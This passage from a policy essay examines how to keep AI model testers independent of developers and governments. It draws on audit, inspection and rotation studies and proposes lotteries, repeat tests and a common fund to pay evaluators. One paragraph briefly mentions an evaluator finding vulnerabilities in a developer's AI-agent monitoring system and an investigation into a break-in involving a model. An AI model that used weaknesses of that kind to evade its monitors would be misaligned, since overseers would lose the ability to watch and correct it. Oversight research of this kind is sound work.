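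Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) found in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that this result did not hold with better data and methods. A record salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began, so illness was bound to fall afterward. The same analysis showed the same apparent benefit in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading. The grades may have changed what restaurants and inspectors did, but the evidence that they prevented serious illness is weak.

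Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) has a better design. From 2009 the US workplace safety agency issued press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000 or $45,000. Workplaces fined just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, so Johnson could compare what happened near each group. After a press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers. Johnson estimated that the agency would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

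That is good evidence that publishing adverse findings can make other companies more careful. The effect would probably differ in size for AI, where the few frontier developers already watch one another closely. Both studies also concern pressure on the inspected companies, and neither measured whether publication made the inspectors fairer, which is the main reason to want disclosure from a politically exposed tester.

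Publishing grades could make a tester more lenient. A restaurant inspector has little reason to inflate a score of 89 that stays private, but may add a point if the restaurant needs a 90 to keep its public A grade. Testers of AI models would face similar pressure if they published only a pass or fail, especially when a model scores near the threshold. Publishing the full scores and the margin of error would reduce that pressure.

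### Channels for developers' staff

Evaluators need some facts that only people inside the developer know. An employee may know that the company sent testers a weaker version of a model or left a bad result out of its report. Laws and contracts can give employees a protected channel, a way to tell a named outside body about a danger without losing their jobs.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows why the terms of such a channel matter. The company accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem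 was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

An outsider can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company may legitimately punish an employee for leaking trade secrets, even to a trusted evaluator. But employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator are safest saying nothing, so the evaluator loses a source whichever account is right.

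Current law leaves a gap in protection for AI company employees who report dangers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, but that list doesn't include private evaluators such as METR. The EU has a confidential reporting tool for the AI Act, and its general whistleblower law now covers breaches of the act, but most employees of the leading developers work in the US.

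A contract between the developer and the evaluator could close much of the gap. It could name people at the evaluator with whom the developer's employees may discuss test results and undisclosed versions of a model, but not weights or source code. It could also require the developer to tell the evaluator if it dismissed anyone who had used this channel, so that the evaluator could ask why.

Political ties make reporting to the government riskier. An employee of a company close to the president might fear that the Commerce Department would pass a complaint on to the company's friends in the White House. An employee of a company the president dislikes might stay silent about a modest flaw for fear that officials would use it to justify a ban. Both would have more reason to speak if they could report to a body outside the president's control, such as a state attorney general or a congressional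 committee with members from both parties.

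## Rotation, random assignment and pay of evaluators

Disclosure can expose a biased test. Governments can also make bias less likely by setting rules on who tests which developer, how long they do so, and who pays. These rules target different sources of bias.

| Arrangement | How it works | Bias it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating individuals | A new person takes over after a set time, within the same organization | Friendships with the developer's staff, shared assumptions, and reluctance to contradict one's own earlier findings |
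| Rotating whole bodies | A different organization takes over | An organization's habits, and its wish to keep a client |
| Random assignment | A lottery picks the tester | Developers' shopping for a lenient tester, and officials' choice of a friendly or hostile one |
| Cooling-off periods | People must wait before they move between a tester and a developer | Loyalty to a former employer, and hope of a future job |
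| Separating payer from tester | Someone other than the developer hires and pays the tester | Fear of losing income after an unwelcome report |

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions and call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the developer. None of these arrangements removes pressure from a shared superior. If the NSA rotated developers among three of its own teams, the teams would still answer to the same director.

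### The Gujarat pollution audits

The best evidence on assignment and pay comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat had needed a yearly audit of their emissions. The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant more than three years in a row, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

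The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a reformed system for 2009 and 2010:

- A lottery assigned each plant an auditor, which the plant had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
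- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. Pay ranged from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust from a boiler's chimney. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59 percent of the readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

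The reforms cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors.

Plants under the reformed system also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up their wastewater. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the estimate. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they thought those readings were genuine.

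The experiment can't show which reform mattered most, because the treated plants got all the reforms together and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The reforms also depend on one another. An auditor chosen by lottery will still skip measurements if the fee doesn't cover them, and a well-paid auditor can still take money from the plant if nobody repeats the readings. Repeat readings do less good if the auditor has to please the plant to be rehired.

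Only the accuracy bonus started at a different time from the other reforms. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported jumped in the reformed group and stayed flat in the other group. The bonus therefore probably helped, but this evidence is weaker than a randomized comparison because something else could have changed in the same season.

Gujarat's old three-year limit on how long an auditor could work for the same plant is a warning for AI policy, because rotation did not keep audits honest while plants could still choose and pay the next auditor. The reforms didn't solve selective participation either. In the first year, 30 percent of the plants under the reformed system and 26 percent of the others filed no audit.

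Repeating a test is also harder in AI than at a chimney, where two laboratories can take measurements with the same instruments. Two teams testing the same model may honestly disagree because one wrote better prompts. In Gujarat, the regulator could act on accurate reports by having a plant's electricity cut off, whereas American and British AI testers have no comparable power over a developer.

### Banks that alternate between supervisors

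Under a 1994 US law, federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, alternating every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues used this schedule to compare the two kinds of supervisor from 1996 to 2010. Because the calendar rather than the bank's condition determined who came next, a consistent difference in grades very probably came from the supervisors.

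Supervisors grade a bank's soundness from 1, the best, to 5. Federal supervisors were about twice as likely as state supervisors to downgrade a bank, and state supervisors were more likely to upgrade it again. A bank's average grade therefore went up and down as the two took turns.

Alternating between federal and state supervisors exposed a difference in how strictly they examined banks. AI testing could expose similar differences if two bodies took turns testing each developer and graded models on a common scale. In banking, however, alternation did not make the lenient supervisors stricter. Banks had previously faced both a federal and a state examination in every cycle, and Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became significantly more lenient after the change because the stricter supervisor came less often.

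Banks also knew in advance which regulator would examine them. There is some evidence that they adjusted their accounts before a federal examination, though they had little time to do so. An AI developer that knew a strict team would do the spring test and a lenient team would do the summer test could hold back its riskier model until summer. Choosing the team by lottery shortly before each test would prevent this.

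Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. State supervisors were more lenient where local unemployment was high, and where they had less money and fewer skilled staff. States with more lenient supervisors also had more bank failures, although weak local economies may have contributed to both. Lucca, a co-author, worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which is part of one of the federal supervisors being compared, so ideally someone outside the Federal Reserve System should check the finding that federal supervisors did better.

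Replacing one state examiner with another would not have removed a bias that came from concern for the state's economy. Similarly, a government that badly wants its AI industry to grow may make all its testers lenient. Rotating tests among its own agencies would not remove that bias, but alternating with a foreign tester might reveal it.

### Repeat visits and lost knowledge

Evidence on rotating individuals is mixed. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) covers seven years of US Food and Drug Administration inspections at medical device factories. The rate of later product recalls was 21 percent higher after an investigator's second visit to the same plant than after the first, and 57 percent higher after the third. Inspection results also predicted future recalls less reliably as the investigator gained experience of the plant.

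The FDA did not assign investigators at random, so it may have sent the same person back to plants it was already worried about. The researchers adjusted for earlier recalls and many other plant features, but such adjustments can miss relevant differences between plants. The figure for third visits is also less certain, because only 171 of the 4,767 inspections were third visits.

The appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* separates investigators' return visits to a plant by who made the previous inspection. Consecutive visits by the same investigator were associated with a higher recall rate, while return visits after a different investigator's inspection were associated with a lower one. Knowing the plant may therefore help, as long as someone else inspects it from time to time. An agency could alternate two investigators so that it keeps both people's knowledge of the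 plant.

Evidence from company audits gives less reason to rotate people. US rules require the partner who leads an audit to hand over to another partner, usually at the same firm, after five years. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz examined a large sample of US public companies from 2008 to 2014. On average, they found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner's fresh perspective improved them.

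Rotation also had drawbacks. Audit teams worked more hours for lower fees after a handover, though both changes later reversed. Firms prepared by having the next partner shadow the current one. Handovers appeared more disruptive, and more likely to affect audit quality, when several team members were new to the client at once.

These findings may differ from those on FDA inspections because a factory inspection depends heavily on one person's alertness, while an audit partner leads a team that others also check. Because of the five-year limit, Gipper and colleagues could not observe very long relationships. The client also keeps paying the same firm after the partner leaves, so partner rotation doesn't show what would happen if the financial tie ended. When Congress rewrote the rules in 2002, three former SEC chairmen testified in favor of rotating whole audit firms, but Congress did not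 require it.

A small AI testing team is probably more like the FDA investigator than the audit firm, because one or two people may decide whether a finding is serious. It also has a lot to lose from rotation. If a team gets ten working days with a model and newcomers need four of them to learn how the developer's filters and logs work, only six are left for testing. A three-person team would keep most of its knowledge if it replaced one member each year and had the new member shadow the last test before joining. No one would then stay longer than three years.

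### A lottery among six teams

Few groups can test a frontier model well, so random assignment would draw from a small pool. Suppose six teams are qualified, and one of them will clear a certain developer's models whatever it finds. If the developer could choose, it would pick that team every time, but a random draw for each release would select that team one time in six on average.

The draw has to be final. If the developer could withdraw its model after an unlucky draw and resubmit it once, its chance of getting the friendly team would rise from 17 to 31 percent (1/6 + 5/6 × 1/6).

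Over several releases the developer will probably still get a friendly clearance. The chance of at least one in six releases is 1 − (5/6)⁶, or 67 percent. A second safeguard, borrowed from Gujarat, is to have another team repeat a random share of the tests. If officials repeat a quarter of them, the chance that at least one of four false clearances gets a second test is:

1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68 percent

The second team also has to be able to find the danger. In the earlier hypothetical, the skilled tester caught 90 percent of dangerous models and the weak one caught 40 percent.

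| Share of tests repeated | At least one of four false clearances gets a second test | An able second team catches at least one | A weak second team catches at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 31% | 15% |
| 25% | 68% | 64% | 34% |
| 50% | 94% | 91% | 59% |

Having weak teams repeat half the tests would catch slightly fewer cases than having able teams repeat a quarter. A government with little money might therefore do better to train its testers before paying for more repetition. The table also assumes that the teams make independent mistakes.

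A false clearance doesn't prove favoritism, because an honest team also misses 10 percent of dangerous models. If further tests confirm that a cleared model was dangerous, the probability that the friendly team cleared it is (1/6) / (1/6 + 5/6 × 0.1), or 67 percent. If the same team clears a second dangerous model from the same developer, the probability that it is the friendly team rises to 95 percent.

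Collecting that evidence could take years. Leading companies release a model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so each would be assigned the friendly team about once a year. Even if every model were dangerous, four false clearances would take about four years. Randomly repeating evaluations exposes a team sooner if it is lenient toward every developer, because it makes the same mistake for all of them. To catch favoritism toward one company sooner, officials could also repeat the evaluation of every cleared model that was close to the danger threshold.

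### A common fund for private verifiers

The lottery would do less good if the developer still paid the evaluators who were drawn. In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed a way to pay independent verification organizations (IVOs). They compare today's AI evaluation market to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. They think a "voluntary accord" supported by leading AI companies and the Trump administration risks repeating this problem.

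Under their proposal, a law would make AI companies pay fees into a common fund, on a sliding scale that reflects how much evaluation they need. An administrator, with no companies or IVOs in its governance, would choose the evaluator and pay it:

1. IVOs bid for an evaluation by submitting a detailed plan of their tests.
2. A committee, whose members serve fixed terms and must declare conflicts of interest, rejects plans that fall short on expertise or security. It compares costs only among the rest.
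3. If several IVOs qualify, published rules on rotation or competition decide which one gets the work.
4. The company may object to an IVO that has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but can't pick a replacement.
5. The administrator pays as the IVO completes agreed stages of the work, whatever the IVO concludes.

The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. The reserve would pay for the second tests in the lottery example. The administrator would not receive the findings, so it could not reward an evaluator for convenient ones.

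Developers should be able to afford the fees. Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and a quarter of the 30 tests need repeating. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit costs up to $600,000. At that price, the fund would need $22.5 million a year, or $4.5 million from each developer. That is less than 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $5 billion.

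The proposal leaves more room for human choice than Gujarat's lottery did. A committee that compares bids can favor an IVO it likes and justify the choice on technical grounds. The committee could instead decide only which IVOs are competent and draw one at random. A random draw would sometimes pass over the best candidate, but nobody could arrange the result.

Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid extra pay for finding more failures, because such pay would encourage IVOs to exaggerate. Gujarat's bonus avoided this problem by rewarding agreement with a second measurement. The same bonus would be risky in AI testing, because a team that found a danger with a new method would lose money if the second team missed it, so teams might learn to run only the standard tests.

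A common fund protects evaluators from company influence more reliably than from political influence. One of the proposal's models is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that inspects company auditors and is funded by compulsory fees. The SEC approves the board's budget and appoints its members, and it removed the board's chairman in 2021, after a change of president. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body overseeing IVOs need not be part of the government. They consider political and ideological conflicts harder to identify than financial ones, and leave them to further research.

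### Evaluators inside the companies

While others designed ways to keep evaluators at a distance from developers, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to hosting embedded evaluators. These are outsiders who get much the same access to a company's systems, staff and documents as an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier trials.

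In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

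Embedded evaluators can examine things that outside tests can't, such as whether staff respond to a warning about a model they use internally. They can also ask the responsible engineer in person about an unexpected finding. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence, because a company's systems change quickly.

A continuous presence also creates the familiarity that rotation is supposed to prevent, which risks cultural capture. Nuclear regulators have a similar problem with inspectors who work full-time at a power plant, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits them to seven years at one site. AI evaluators would need a much shorter limit, since a developer may replace its main model several times a year.

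The developer also still chooses its evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation practice. The two companies had already announced a multiyear partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's clients. Accenture would have a lot to lose from a damaging report, even if its evaluators are excellent. Kalkar and colleagues say that IVOs should not sell advice to the companies they evaluate, and a sensible rule would also cover other business with those companies.

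Access and publication remain in dispute. In October, Anthropic promised "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", a commitment Kalkar and colleagues call vague. They also report tensions over what evaluators may publish. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators publish a detailed report at least quarterly and keep editorial control. The developer could remove only sensitive information, and the evaluators would tell readers if a removal affected the conclusions. A developer that refused an access request would have to tell the evaluators why.

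Rotation is especially awkward for embedded evaluators because they learn trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues mention cooling-off periods as a way to protect a developer's intellectual property, while Brundage and colleagues want them in order to protect the evaluator's independence. Whatever their purpose, cooling-off periods reduce the number of people available. Suppose 30 people are qualified, each posting lasts six months, and an evaluator must then wait a year before entering a rival's offices. Each person can be inside a company for six months in every 18, so only ten can be inside companies at a time. The other 20 could design tests or repeat those that don't require access to trade secrets.

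Embedding has a political advantage because METR doesn't answer to the president. If a fund paid METR's evaluators and a lottery assigned them to companies, they would also depend less on either developer.

### Clearances, delay and control of the draw

Security clearances could reduce the number of teams eligible for random assignment. The benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is classified, so a private team would need clearances to use it. If only two of the six teams had them, and one was the team friendly to the developer, the developer's chance of being assigned that team would rise from one in six to one in two.

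The government could also use clearances to exclude a team it disliked. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election, and ordered the suspension of clearances at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. To limit this power, officials could keep the classified part of each review small, let uncleared teams do the rest, and clear more teams well before any draw.

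Delay is easier to manage. A review of at most 30 days leaves little time to choose a team, sign contracts and explain a developer's systems. Officials could draw teams every six months rather than at each release, so that teams could prepare before they knew which model was coming. This would give a developer more time to win over its team, so each team should serve for months rather than years. The second test of a closed model could take place after release, but an open-weight model would have to be tested the second time before release.

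The most serious objection to random assignment is that a political official may control the draw. If the draw is private, the official can repeat it until the team they want comes up. A public procedure would prevent this. Officials could publish a numbered list of eligible teams and announce that the next result of a state lottery would select the number. Anyone could then check the choice, and nobody in the government could have predicted it.

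Officials could still influence the draw by controlling the list of teams. If one of the original six teams was friendly and officials added three more friendly teams, a fair draw would pick a friendly team four times in nine. A body appointed by several authorities, including Congress if the law allows it, should therefore decide which teams to add or remove. That body should publish its reasons, and a removal should take effect only after the team has finished the tests it has already drawn.
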